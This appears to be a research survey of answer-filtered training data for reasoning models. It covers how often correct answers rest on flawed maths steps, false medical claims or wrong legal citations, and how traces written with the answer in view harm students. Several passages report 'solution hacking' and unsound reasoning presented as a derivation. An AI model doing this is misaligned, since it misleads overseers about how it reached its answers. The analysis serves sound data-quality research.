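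Accuracy generally rose with N under all four methods, both when a program checked only the final answers and when people also checked the reasoning. But the gap between the two measures did not close under any method, so choosing from more samples did not eliminate the false positives. This was also true of the tree searches, even though a model scored their individual steps.

For Qwen2.5-Math-72B, the false-positive rate was lowest on the MATH problems and highest on Omni-MATH. Flawed solutions were also longer than the average solution with a correct answer, by 63% on the MATH problems and 20% on AIME. Longer solutions have more places for an error, but length explains only part of the difference in rates between the benchmarks, because flawed solutions to Omni-MATH problems were shorter than those to AIME problems and yet much more common.

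The "Miracle Steps" paper reports a similar pattern. Among solutions with correct answers, its annotators judged 14% to be flawed on MATH500 (44 of 316), 41% on AIME (29 of 71), 45% on AMC (107 of 236) and 53% on OlympiadBench (124 of 236). These figures combine solutions from the answer-trained model and a second version. The percentages do not follow difficulty exactly, since AIME is harder than AMC but had a lower percentage of flawed solutions.

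False positives inflate pass@N more than best-of-N. When Wang and colleagues checked only final answers on AIME, pass@N was far above best-of-N, but the gap was much smaller after annotators removed the false positives. Many of the extra problems that pass@N counted as solved had only flawed solutions, so a better reward model could find fewer correct solutions among the samples than the original gap suggested. The "Miracle Steps" paper reports that, with 1,024 attempts, its own model's pass@N on AIME 2024 was about 58% by final answer alone, but 27% when an automatic judge also had to approve the reasoning.

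Like pass@N, an answer filter does not rank attempts by quality, so it accepts flawed solutions that reach the correct answer. A developer who keeps only the solution that a reward model scores highest for each problem should get a lower false-positive rate, but would have to run the reward model and would lose some variety.

On 90 AIME problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers had a false-positive rate of 25.9% (7 flawed solutions out of 27), compared with 16.0% (4 out of 25) for the standard instruction-tuned version. With so few solutions, the difference could easily be chance.

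The researchers also examined a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes a long private chain of reasoning followed by a short solution for the reader. Of 69 responses with correct answers, two had errors in the short solution although the long reasoning was correct. In many others, the short solution left out so much that the annotators had trouble checking it. For such models, the false-positive rate depends on which part the annotators read.

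### Questions chosen to provoke the problem

The "Miracle Steps" paper tested whether stronger models make the same mistakes. It used 32 difficult questions that its small Qwen model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but only through flawed reasoning. Four leading models of 2025 each answered every question once, and people checked all the responses.

| Model | Flawed solutions among those with correct answers | Rate |
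|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 of 29 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 27 | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 11 of 26 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 12 of 25 | 48% |

Any model should have a higher error rate on these questions than on ordinary problems, because the researchers chose questions whose answers flawed reasoning could reach. Models from three other companies made similar mistakes on them, which shows that the difficulty lies partly in the questions. The rates are weaker evidence of how the four models compare. One solution more or less changes a rate by 3 or 4 percentage points, and o4-mini's rate may be too high because its solutions were so brief that annotators struggled to follow them.

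One problem in the set is to find how many pairs of positive numbers (a, b) satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. The answer is one. A sound solution can use the fact that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. This gives the three brackets lower bounds of 2√(2a), 4√b and 2√(2ab), which multiply to 32ab. The two sides are therefore equal only if each bracket equals its lower bound, which requires a = 1/2 and b = 1.

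Claude found this pair by trial, tried some other values without success, and claimed there were no more. GPT-5 simplified without checking for a zero denominator, and o4-mini made an error in substituting variables. All three answered "one". In another question, about two rectangles with four corners on the same line, every model's solution left out the different orders in which the corners could lie.

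### Measurements on newer models

The largest study of newer models uses a broader definition of a flaw. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call solution hacking, where a model gets the right answer by a shortcut that avoids the reasoning the problem is meant to test. They collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition problems and Humanity's Last Exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry. A panel of three language models judged the solutions, and no model judged its own solutions.

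Among solutions with correct answers, the panel flagged 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's as hacked, 11.0% of Kimi K3's, 21.0% of GPT-5.5's and 23.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's. The highest rate was 44.1%, for the much older GPT-4.1. Gemini's low rate may be partly due to a stricter rule. Because Gemini 3.1 Pro was on the panel, only the other two judges assessed its solutions, and both had to agree that a solution was hacked. For models outside the panel, two votes out of three were enough.

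The rates also depend on the panel's accuracy. Experts with PhDs had labelled 300 solutions, about a third of them as hacked. The panel missed 39% of the hacked solutions and wrongly flagged 17% of the others. Since the misses outnumbered the false alarms, Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds. But whether they are lower bounds depends on how common hacking is. If only 10% of solutions were hacked and the panel made errors at the same rates, it would flag about 21%. On easy problems, the panel flagged only 2.2% of all solutions, so its false alarm rate there must be lower than 17%. On hard problems, the true rates could be higher or lower than the reported ones.

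Some of the flagged solutions are sound. In one problem, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root to find that the primes must be near 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. The match proves that the answer is right, because every number has only one prime factorisation. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model searched for the answer instead of deriving it by number theory. A developer who wants true and complete reasoning in the training data would have no reason to reject this solution.

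A further experiment suggests that models use shortcuts mainly when they have no proper solution. The researchers told three models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to give up instead. With the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems. The share of correct answers without shortcuts fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. If the models could have solved the problems properly, this share should have risen once they could no longer use shortcuts.

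Lu and colleagues measured false positives while training an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. About half of the questions were mathematical. In one pass through the training data, the model wrote about 230,000 responses. Two judge models, which were given a full reference solution, identified 20,600 of them (8.9%) as correct answers with flawed reasoning. That is about 15% of the responses with correct answers, assuming that every response the judges accepted also had the right answer. People inspected 1,000 such cases and confirmed 95.8%. The researchers had removed the easiest questions before training, which probably raised the rate of false positives.

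The highest rates of flawed solutions among correct answers come from problems that call for a full proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When the final answer was right, the whole solution was right in 12.5% of cases for OpenAI's o1, 14.3% for o3-mini, and never for DeepSeek-R1 and two other models. The first two figures match one success in eight and one in seven, so the underlying counts may be very small. These models are also old by now, and an Olympiad grader expects much more rigour than an ordinary maths question requires.

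### Which flaws count

Much of the variation between these rates comes from different definitions of a flawed solution. The definitions differ most on whether to count skipped steps, harmless slips, and errors that the model corrects before it finishes.

| | Skipped step | Harmless slip | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Miracle Steps" paper | Flaw if the result appears without a derivation | Flaw | Not a flaw |
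| Wang and colleagues | Flaw if the step is essential | Annotators may ignore it | Not a flaw |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Not a flaw in itself | Flaw | Flaw |
| Ren and colleagues | Flaw if it replaces the reasoning under test | Not a hack | Not a hack |

The false-positive rate depends heavily on which flaws count. By their own rules, Yeadon and colleagues found 24 flawed solutions among 154 correct answers to physics questions, a rate of 15.6%. The rate falls to 10.4% without the eight solutions in which the model corrected or abandoned the error, and to 1.3% if only the two lucky solutions count. The other studies' rules might also add some solutions, because Yeadon and colleagues did not treat an omitted derivation as an error.

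Even with shared rules, people disagree about individual solutions. In a pilot study for the same paper, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. They disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an idea and drops it. In the main study, the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers.

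How much a solution may leave out is a matter of convention. A proof for experts can skip steps that a textbook would include. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tries to define the limit in its instructions for a model that grades proofs. The instructions distinguish between skipping a step that follows with little effort and calling a step trivial when the reason is not immediately clear. A proof passes if it would earn at least five of seven points in a competition, so a "correct" proof can still have some gaps.

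Language models also give different verdicts on proofs with harmless slips. *LemmaBench* (2026), a test based on research mathematics, describes a proof with one unjustified clause that the rest of the proof never uses. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the proof, but GPT-5 rejected it, even though it wrote in its explanation that the main argument was correct and did not use the clause.

A useful way to judge a flawed step in training data is to check whether it would give a wrong answer to a similar problem. Dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0 may be harmless in one problem, but as a habit it will lose solutions in others. Assuming symmetry or trusting a pattern after four cases can also work in one problem and fail in another. A single miscalculated decimal is still an error, but it is less likely to teach a method that fails on other problems. By this standard, failing to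 check a precondition can matter more than an arithmetic error, although some annotators would excuse the missing check as a minor omission.

A single false-positive rate does not show these differences. When "Miracle Steps" trained a second model with rewards for its reasoning, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, but errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The second model wrote longer solutions and checked its work more often, which gave it more chances to slip. In one solution, it correctly proved that the moving point returns to its position after every two rounds, but then miscalculated a coordinate while checking the result. Under a rule that counts every false statement, this solution is as flawed as the earlier one that confused operations with rounds.

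## False claims and wrong citations behind correct answers

In mathematics, later steps usually depend on earlier ones, so a mistake often leads to a wrong answer. In a factual explanation, several claims may separately support the same conclusion, so the answer can still be right even if one of them is false.

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which vitamin a patient with scurvy lacks, and the options are A, B1, C and D. A model writes that a lack of vitamin A causes rickets, a lack of B1 causes beriberi and a lack of D causes night blindness, so the answer must be C. The answer is correct, but the model has swapped two diseases. Rickets comes from a lack of vitamin D, and night blindness from a lack of vitamin A. The swap doesn't change the answer because the model rules out both A and D anyway.

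An answer filter checks only the letter of the chosen option. One choice among four carries as much information as two yes/no answers, while a medical explanation may contain a dozen separate claims. Adding more options would make guessing harder but would rarely catch an error like this swap.

### An audit of medical reasoning

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, measured how often a student model, Qwen3-8B, made false medical claims before and after distillation. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote solutions to training questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

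The student learned only from traces that had passed an answer filter. The researchers mention this in an appendix, where they say that a second experiment, like the main one, kept only questions the teacher had answered correctly. They did not train a student on unfiltered traces, so the study does not show what difference the filter made.

The distillation improved the student on the usual measures. On 1,273 test questions, its accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% with a single answer per question, and from 74.7% to 84.4% with 64-sample voting, which takes the most common of 64 answers to each question. The student's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely than before.

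Jiang and colleagues then checked the reasoning. They took one trace per question, split it into steps, and gave the language model Kimi-K2.6 one step at a time, along with the question, the options and the correct answer. They instructed it to ignore tone and confidence and judge only whether the medical content was wrong. Excluding steps it labelled "uncertain", the model judged 30.6% of the student's steps wrong before training and 50.3% afterwards. The rate for the teacher's traces on the test questions was 17.3%, so the student did not simply copy its teacher's mistakes.

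The student wrote fewer steps after training, about 7.0 per question instead of 8.8, but more of them were wrong. The number of errors rose from 3,117 to 4,113, while the number of correct steps fell from 7,081 to 4,058. The error rate rose whether or not the student's answers were correct:

| Questions | Step errors before training | Step errors after training |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 30.6% | 50.3% |
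| 943 that the student answered correctly after training | 25.9% | 40.5% |
| 784 that it answered correctly both times | 22.1% | 37.5% |
| 207 that it answered wrongly both times | 49.4% | 74.8% |

Traces with wrong answers contain more errors, so filtering by answer would help somewhat. If a developer kept only the trained student's traces with correct answers, perhaps to teach another model, the judged error rate would fall from 50.3% to 40.5%. That is still higher than the 30.6% for the original student's unfiltered traces.

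The student answered 784 questions correctly both before and after training. In its traces for these questions, the judge found 1,386 errors before training and 1,770 after, or about 1.8 and 2.3 per trace. Jiang and colleagues do not report how many of these traces had at least one error, so the false-positive rate is unknown.

### How reliable the percentages are

Jiang and colleagues warn that these percentages depend on the judge and do not show how many steps are really false. They had two other models judge the traces for 500 of the questions. The error rate rose from 9.7% before training to 17.3% afterwards with GLM-4-32B as the judge, and from 18.2% to 26.0% with Hunyuan-A13B. Kimi-K2.6's judgments had also shown an increase, but the two other models left more than half of the steps undecided. If every undecided step counts as correct, their increases shrink to 1.6 and 0.25 percentage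 points, compared with 18.1 for Kimi-K2.6, so the evidence for a large increase comes mainly from Kimi-K2.6.

The researchers tested several other explanations on the same 500 questions. Seeing the correct answer might have biased the judge against steps that considered other options, but with the answer hidden, the rate still rose from 28.8% to 46.2%. The student also wrote smoother prose after training, which might have affected the rate. To test this, the researchers had a model rewrite the steps from before training as prose and those from after training as a numbered outline. The rate still rose, from 26.1% to 47.7%.

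When the judge was shown the answer, it found the largest increase in steps that propose or weigh possible diagnoses, from 31.1% to 61.8%. This result held up less well than the others when the judge was not shown the answer, with an increase of only 33.2% to 43.3%, which could be chance.

A clinical expert also judged 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. The estimated error rates were 27.4% for the original student, 40.7% for the distilled one and 2.4% for the teacher. These estimates still depend partly on the language model judge, because the researchers chose the steps from separate groups and then weighted the results to match that judge's overall proportions. The sample is also small; if each model contributed 50 steps, the 13.3-point difference between the two versions of the student would have a standard error of roughly 9 points. The clinician's results agree with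 the direction of the change but provide little information about its size. They are much stronger evidence that the teacher's traces were better than the student's.

### Where the effect stops

The student could choose better answers without learning more medicine. In 123 of the 159 questions that voting corrected, the right option had already been the original student's second most common answer, and training moved enough votes to put it first. The student also didn't seem to choose an answer first and then write reasoning to fit it. The probability it gave to its eventual answer before writing any reasoning fell from 0.75 to 0.64 after training.

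Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with other students and other tests. In the table, accuracy refers to a single answer per question.

| Student and test | Accuracy | Step errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |
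| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA (medical) | 59.6% → 59.4% | 32.2% → 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedBullets5 (medical) | 53.4% → 57.4% | 65.5% → 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K (arithmetic) | 92.4% → 92.6% | 6.7% → 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |

The increase was smaller in the larger Qwen students, and there was no clear change on ARC-Challenge, where explanations are short and closely tied to the answer. The error rate rose on GSM8K, but the teacher's traces had a higher error rate (8.8%) than the original student's. The researchers therefore do not treat this as the same effect as the increase in medicine, which occurred even though the teacher's traces had a lower error rate.

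Mistral-7B appeared to improve in both respects. The researchers suggest it was weak enough at the start to learn medicine as well as style from the traces. But the judge was uncertain about 14.9% of its steps after training, compared with 0.1% before. If all the uncertain steps count as errors, the improvement disappears.

The researchers suggest that, in general, the risk is greatest when a short answer rests on a long justification and the student model can imitate expert writing without the knowledge behind it. The medical results fit this explanation, but the researchers have not identified what happens during training to cause the errors.

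### Correct verdicts in law

Legal questions also combine short answers with long justifications. *LegalDrill*, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), uses yes/no questions about contracts, privacy policies and tax law. The researchers measured accuracy in the usual way, then had a language model check each response for legal errors. The judge had to fail any response with a wrong verdict, so the difference between the two scores consists of correct verdicts with faulted reasoning. As a share of all correct verdicts, these come to:

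| Task | Qwen3-30B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying types of contract clause | 3% | 0% |
| Interpreting consumer contracts | 6% | 17% |
| Matching descriptions to privacy policies | 22% | 10% |
| Applying tax rules to facts | 41% | 25% |

The rates are highest where the model has to apply a rule to facts, and lowest where it only has to recognise a type of clause. However, the judge was Qwen3-8B, which is much smaller than Qwen3-30B and may have misjudged difficult tax questions more often than easy contract questions.

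Li and colleagues argue that answer filtering is too coarse for legal training data because it checks only the verdict. In their alternative, a model diagnoses a small student's mistakes and turns each one into a general instruction. A teacher then writes one response that makes the mistake and another that corrects it, and the student learns to prefer the correction. On the tax task, this raised the accuracy of a student with 1.7 billion parameters from 66% to 73%. But the share of its correct verdicts whose reasoning was faulted fell only from 44% to 42%.

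One of the paper's examples suggests that the corrected responses can themselves be unsound. An app's privacy policy lists the data that the app may collect automatically, including the "Wi-Fi mac address in your area", which identifies network hardware. The question is whether the policy describes advertising networks or other third parties collecting the user's MAC address, and the reference answer is yes. The teacher's corrected response also concludes yes, so it would pass an answer filter. It reaches this conclusion partly because the policy doesn't prohibit such collection, but a policy can fail to prohibit something without describing it. The response also says that the clause restricts precise location data, but the clause quoted in the paper has no such restriction and lists the device's location among the data the app may collect. This false claim appears to come from the instruction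 about mistakes, which used precise location as its example.

A trace can also contradict its own answer. In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on case-analysis questions from Chinese judicial exams, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy rose from 29.3% to 58.5%, but the share of responses with logical fallacies rose from 7% to 31%. Of the 1,236 correct answers after training, 285 (23%) did not match the options the model had endorsed in its reasoning. In some of these, the answer included only some of the options the reasoning had accepted.

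To reduce these contradictions, Lin and colleagues had a small general-purpose model read the reasoning, list the options it endorsed, and penalise any mismatch with the final answer. With this and other changes to the training, only 42 of 1,192 correct answers (3.5%) were inconsistent with their reasoning. The check requires little legal knowledge, so a small model can do it, but it can't detect a false statement of law that leads to the chosen option.

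*RADO* (Tan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tries to check the content as well. Its reward is the product of three scores, each 0 or 1, for the format, the reasoning and the answer, so a correct answer gets no reward if the reward model rejects the reasoning. A separate audit model, which can search the web and run calculations, looks for mistakes in the reward model's scores, and the researchers use its findings to improve the reward model.

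Giving the audit model search and calculation tools clearly improved accuracy. On LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, the base model averaged 73.9% and the full method 81.1%. Without the tools, the method averaged 77.2%, about the same as ordinary GRPO with no audit model (77.3%). On a set of professional medical questions, the full method scored 80.5%, but without the tools it scored 74.8%, slightly below the base model's 75.4%. One plausible reason is that an auditor without outside sources can check a factual claim only against what it already knows, which may include the same mistakes.

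The evidence that the reasoning itself improved is weaker. Three outside language models rated the legal reasoning on a scale from 1 to 7, and the method's scores ranged from 6.37 to 6.61. GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose model without this training, scored between 6.38 and 6.52, and one of the three models gave it the higher score.

### When the citation is wrong

A citation can be wrong in at least four ways. The source may not exist, or it may not support the claim. It may support the claim even though the model never used it, for instance if the model produced the answer from its training and then found a passage to match. In law, a provision may be real and accurately quoted but not apply to the case, because the facts do not meet its conditions or because a later law has replaced it.

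An unused source makes the trace unfaithful, although every statement in it may still be true. The other three errors make the trace unsound. All four can leave the answer unchanged.

In an invented housing law, section 12 requires 30 days' notice to end a tenancy of up to one year, and section 14 requires 60 days' notice to end a longer one. A landlord gives 10 days' notice to a tenant of three years, and a model must decide whether the notice is valid. It writes, "Section 12 requires 30 days' notice. The landlord gave only 10, so the notice is not valid." The verdict is correct, so the response passes the filter, but the tenancy falls under section 14. If the landlord had given 45 days' notice, the same reasoning would have led to the wrong verdict.

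Most simple citation checks would also accept this trace:

| Check | Result for section 12 |
|---|---|
| Does the section exist? | Pass |
| Is it among the sections the model received? | Pass |
| Does its text support the sentence that cites it? | Pass |
| Is it on the reference list of applicable sections? | Fail |

The last check requires someone with legal knowledge to prepare the list.

### Rewarding correct citations

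Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, used checks of this kind as rewards. Their test, NitiBench, has one part on general business law and a harder part on tax rulings. For each question, a search system gives the model about ten sections of law, and the model writes its reasoning, an answer and a list of citations.

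The reward for citations has three parts. The model earns up to 1 point for following the required format, up to 0.5 for citing only sections that it received, and up to 1 for the F1 score of its citations against the reference list. F1 combines precision, the share of cited sections that are correct, with recall, the share of correct sections that the model cites:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

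In the housing example, a model that cites only section 12 has an F1 of 0. Citing both sections gives a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so F1 is 2/3. But if the model reasons from section 12 and cites only section 14, F1 is 1 even though the reasoning is still wrong.

Good answers often came with poor citations. On the business-law questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored 0.897 for coverage, which measures how much of the reference answer a response contains, but 0.595 for citation F1. GPT-4o had lower coverage (0.852) but a better citation score (0.714). Both scores range from 0 to 1, so the gap of about 0.30 between Claude's averages means that at least 30% of its responses scored higher for coverage than for citations.

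Akarajaradwong and colleagues then trained a Thai version of Qwen2.5-7B, once with the citation rewards alone and once with an additional reward for answers similar to the reference. The results for business law were:

| Training | Citation F1 | Coverage | Share not contradicting the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.43 | 0.56 | 82% |
| Citation rewards only | 0.67 | 0.55 | 80% |
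| Citation and answer rewards | 0.70 | 0.72 | 86% |

Rewarding only citations made the model much better at choosing sections to cite but did not improve its answers. Rewarding correct answers as well improved the citations further, which suggests that the two skills are connected.

The improvement did not carry over to the tax rulings, where the model's citation F1 was 0.19 before training and 0.17 after training with citation rewards alone. With the answer reward added, F1 rose to 0.25, but coverage fell from 0.34 to 0.25. Some of the difficulty comes from the search system, which found the relevant tax sections much less reliably than the business-law ones, and the model can't correctly cite sections it didn't receive.

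### Unsupported information in correct answers

*FineRef* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies citations in long answers to general questions. It distinguishes citations that do not support the claim from citations that support it but are irrelevant to the question. In one example, the question is when the United States broke away from England. The response cites a suitable passage for the date of the Treaty of Paris, but cites a passage about former German and Ottoman territories for the first step towards independence. It also adds a sentence about American troops in the Gulf War and cites a passage on that subject.

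One method teaches a model to write an answer, label each citation as correct, unsupported or irrelevant, and then write a corrected answer. To build the training data, a small model estimates whether a passage supports a sentence, and another judges relevance. The filter is stricter than checking the answer alone, because it keeps a correction only if both its citations and its answer reach a minimum score and are better than in the first attempt.

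The benchmark measures how much of the reference information each response contains, and how much of that also appears in the passages the model received. The rest is correct, but no citation to those passages could support it. Before training, this unsupported information made up 21% of the correct information from Mistral-Orca-7B on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, and 40% on ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations. After training, it made up 15% and 27%.

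These are the closest measurements in the NitiBench and FineRef studies to a rate of unsupported citations among correct answers. However, they count pieces of information rather than citations, and the model may have left some of that information uncited. They also miss cases where the supporting passage was available but the model cited another one.

The same study also compared two models that would have seemed about equal if only their answers had been checked. On ASQA, the untrained Mistral model's responses contained 39.5% of the reference information, and those of a version trained on a few ELI5 examples contained 38.5%. But their citation F1 scores were 5.7 and 71.7 out of 100, respectively. The untrained model probably left out most citations or did not write them in the expected form.

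### What a citation check misses

A database lookup can confirm that a source exists, and a model that compares two texts can estimate whether the source supports a sentence. The second check was fairly reliable in the FineRef study, where two people reviewed the automatic labels for 400 test questions and found more than 90% of them correct. Neither check covers claims without a citation, so neither would have flagged the vitamin example, where the model cited nothing.

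The checks also depend on the source being right. A support check will accept a sentence backed by a repealed section of law unless the developer keeps the collection of laws up to date. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* ranks candidates by how well their quotations match the document, but a model can quote a document exactly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

None of these checks shows whether the model used the source. In the standard NitiBench format, the model lists its citations after the answer, so it could choose them to fit a conclusion it had already reached. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tried putting the citations first, but citation F1 on the business-law questions fell from 0.70 to 0.65. Even then, the model could have picked an answer before writing anything. A more direct test would be to change a relevant detail in the cited passage, such as the notice period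 in section 14. If the model still gives the old answer, it probably did not get it from the passage.

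## Traces written with the answer in view

An answer filter leaves no training data for problems the generator never solves. *HEAL* reports that one teacher, Qwen3-32B, failed all 64 attempts on about 13% of the hard problems from AIME 2025. The common remedy is answer-conditioned generation, in which the developer shows the generator the correct answer and asks for a trace that reaches it.

### Rationalisation in STaR

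Zelikman and colleagues added this step, which they called rationalisation, to their loop of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning. When GPT-J answered a training question wrongly, they asked it again with the correct answer marked. In one of their example prompts, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. The rationale given is that the answer should be a place where people put groceries before checking out, and that a grocery cart fits best. Before training, the researchers removed the hint, so that the model appeared to have found the answer unaided.

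They still filtered these traces by final answer, but the filter could remove few of them, because any model that follows the instruction will end with the right answer, whatever reasoning it writes first. *HEAL* gives an extreme example: "Since the reference answer is 36, the Final Answer is 36". Showing the model the answer raises g, the chance that an unsound trace reaches the right answer, to nearly 1, so filtering barely changes the odds that a trace is sound.

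A model given the answer fails the filter only if it is too weak to follow the instruction. Even with the answer as a hint, GPT-J produced no usable trace for 13% of the CommonsenseQA training questions. On GSM8K, this use of hints, called rationalisation, added traces for only 0.5% of the questions.

Rationalisation raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5% and on GSM8K from 10.1% to 10.7%. However, the models that used it were also trained on more questions, so these gains do not show whether traces written with the answer in view are as good as ordinary ones.

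### The same problems with and without the answer

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B write traces for the same maths problems under two prompts. The blind prompt contained only the problem, while the other also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They sampled two traces per problem under each prompt, kept the first one with a correct answer, and retained the 935 problems that the model solved under both prompts. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of traces, with identical settings.

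| Test | Blind traces | Answer-conditioned traces |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500, all problems | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| MATH-500, easiest level | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% |

These are averages over three training runs. The AIME tests together have only 60 problems, but the loss was at least 26.7 percentage points in every run. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before training, so the blind traces left its score about the same and the answer-conditioned ones made it much worse. A weaker starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, improved with either set, from 79.6% to 89.7% with blind traces and to 82.4% with answer-conditioned ones. A developer who tried only answer-conditioned traces on this model would have seen a gain and might have concluded that the method worked.

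Qwen3-8B could solve all 935 problems without help, but developers normally show the answer only when the generator has failed. Lee and colleagues also tested that case. They started with a set of blind, correct traces and added answer-conditioned traces for the problems the generator had failed. The additions lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 95.2% to 91.2%, and from 92.2% to 90.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model. These losses are smaller than in the 935-problem experiment, perhaps because the added problems also taught the models something new.

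The answer-conditioned traces were on average about 5,800 characters shorter than the blind ones. To test whether length explained the loss, the researchers cut each blind trace to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart and trained a student on the shortened traces. The student scored 95.0%, so the loss must come from what the answer-conditioned traces contain.

### The answer near the start

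Lee and colleagues suspected that the model was arguing towards the answer instead of deriving it. To look for signs of this, they counted the traces in which the answer appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning. It appeared that early in 47.4% of answer-conditioned traces and 26.6% of blind ones. Some of the blind cases are presumably early guesses, or small numbers that happen to appear in the working.

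The researchers then split the answer-conditioned traces into those that state the answer early and the rest, and trained a separate student on each group. To control for any differences between the problems in the two groups, they also trained a separate student on the blind traces for each set of problems.

| Group of problems | Blind traces | Answer-conditioned traces |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stated early (438) | 94.0% | 64.2% |
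| Answer stated later or never (497) | 94.8% | 86.2% |

The early group lost 29.8 points and the other group lost 8.6. The choice of problems cannot account for the difference, because the two blind students scored about the same. The difference averaged 16.9 points over three training runs.

Lee and colleagues also deleted the line where the answer first appears in each early trace. This removed about 1.4% of the text and raised the student's accuracy from 64.2% to 88.8%. Most of the damage therefore came from that line, which was true because the answer was correct. They did not check whether the other steps were sound. Even if every step were sound, the trace could still be bad training data, and checking it for false statements would give no reason to reject it.

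On new problems, with no answer shown, the student trained on answer-conditioned traces tended to give its answer earlier than the student trained on blind traces. Its eventual answer appeared in the first fifth of its reasoning 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the other student. On problems that both solved, the gap was 9.8 points. Some of the gap reflects length, because a fifth of a longer trace covers more text. Within a fixed number of characters, the gap was only 2 to 4 points.

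The same student gave no usable answer within 32,768 tokens on 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the blind-trained student. On problems that both finished, it was still 9.5 points less accurate. Its traces were about 29% longer than the blind-trained student's, although it had trained on shorter ones. Lee and colleagues argue that it had never learned to derive an unknown answer, and so wrote at length without settling on one. Committing to an early guess could make this worse, since no valid argument supports a wrong answer.

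### Changing the instruction

The prompt in the main experiment both showed the answer and asked the model to reason towards it. Lee and colleagues separated these two effects by keeping the answer visible and changing the instruction. When they told the model to derive the solution first and reveal the answer only at the end, the student scored 90.7%, a loss of 4.3 points instead of 16.2. With two neutral prompts, the losses were 1.3 and 0.7 points, so seeing the answer did little harm in itself.

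The experiment tested this simple fix only on problems the model could already solve, and the model may have solved them without using the answer. On a problem it can't solve, a neutral prompt might produce another failed attempt or the same backward argument as before.

The loss also varied by model, from 1.2 to 29.8 points across eight models that trained on their own traces. It was larger for models that showed a larger increase in stating the answer early when they could see it (a correlation of 0.96). Developers could therefore check a sample of traces for this increase before paying for training, although eight models is a small basis for a prediction. Qwen3-8B also lost 14.8 and 10.2 points when it trained on traces from two other model families. In programming, showing the reference solution lowered the student's pass rate on an extended version of MBPP from 68.3% to 58.8%, even though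 every training program had passed its tests.

Multiple-choice benchmarks showed no clear loss. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the blind-trained student scored 54.8% and the other 54.0%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they scored 37.6% and 40.2%. Lee and colleagues attribute this to how little derivation it takes to choose an option. But both students had trained on maths traces, so although the damage did not spread to multiple-choice questions, answer-conditioned explanations of such questions may still be unsafe to train on.

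Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026) trained students on such explanations in *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*. For each multiple-choice question from MMLU-Pro, they gave the teacher the correct option and told it to write as if it were solving the question from scratch. Students trained on these explanations did worse than students trained on the teacher's ordinary traces, some of which had wrong answers.

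### Two different distributions

Filtered traces and answer-conditioned traces all end in the right answer, but they come from different probability distributions. Given a question x, a model writes each possible trace z with some probability p(z | x). Filtering removes the traces that miss the correct answer y and leaves the proportions among the others unchanged. The traces that remain follow what statisticians call the posterior distribution:

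p(z | x, y) = p(z | x) / p(y | x) if z ends in y, and 0 otherwise

Here p(y | x) is the chance that a single attempt reaches the answer. A model given the answer in its prompt does not sample from this distribution, because it is continuing a different text. It may favour traces that it would almost never write from the question alone.

Suppose that on a hard problem a model writes a sound derivation in 2% of its attempts, reaches the correct answer by luck in 1%, and fails in the rest. Two thirds of the traces that pass the filter are sound. When shown the answer, the same model might state it at the start of 60% of its traces. SFT on these traces makes the model more likely to start with an answer on new problems, where it hasn't been shown one.

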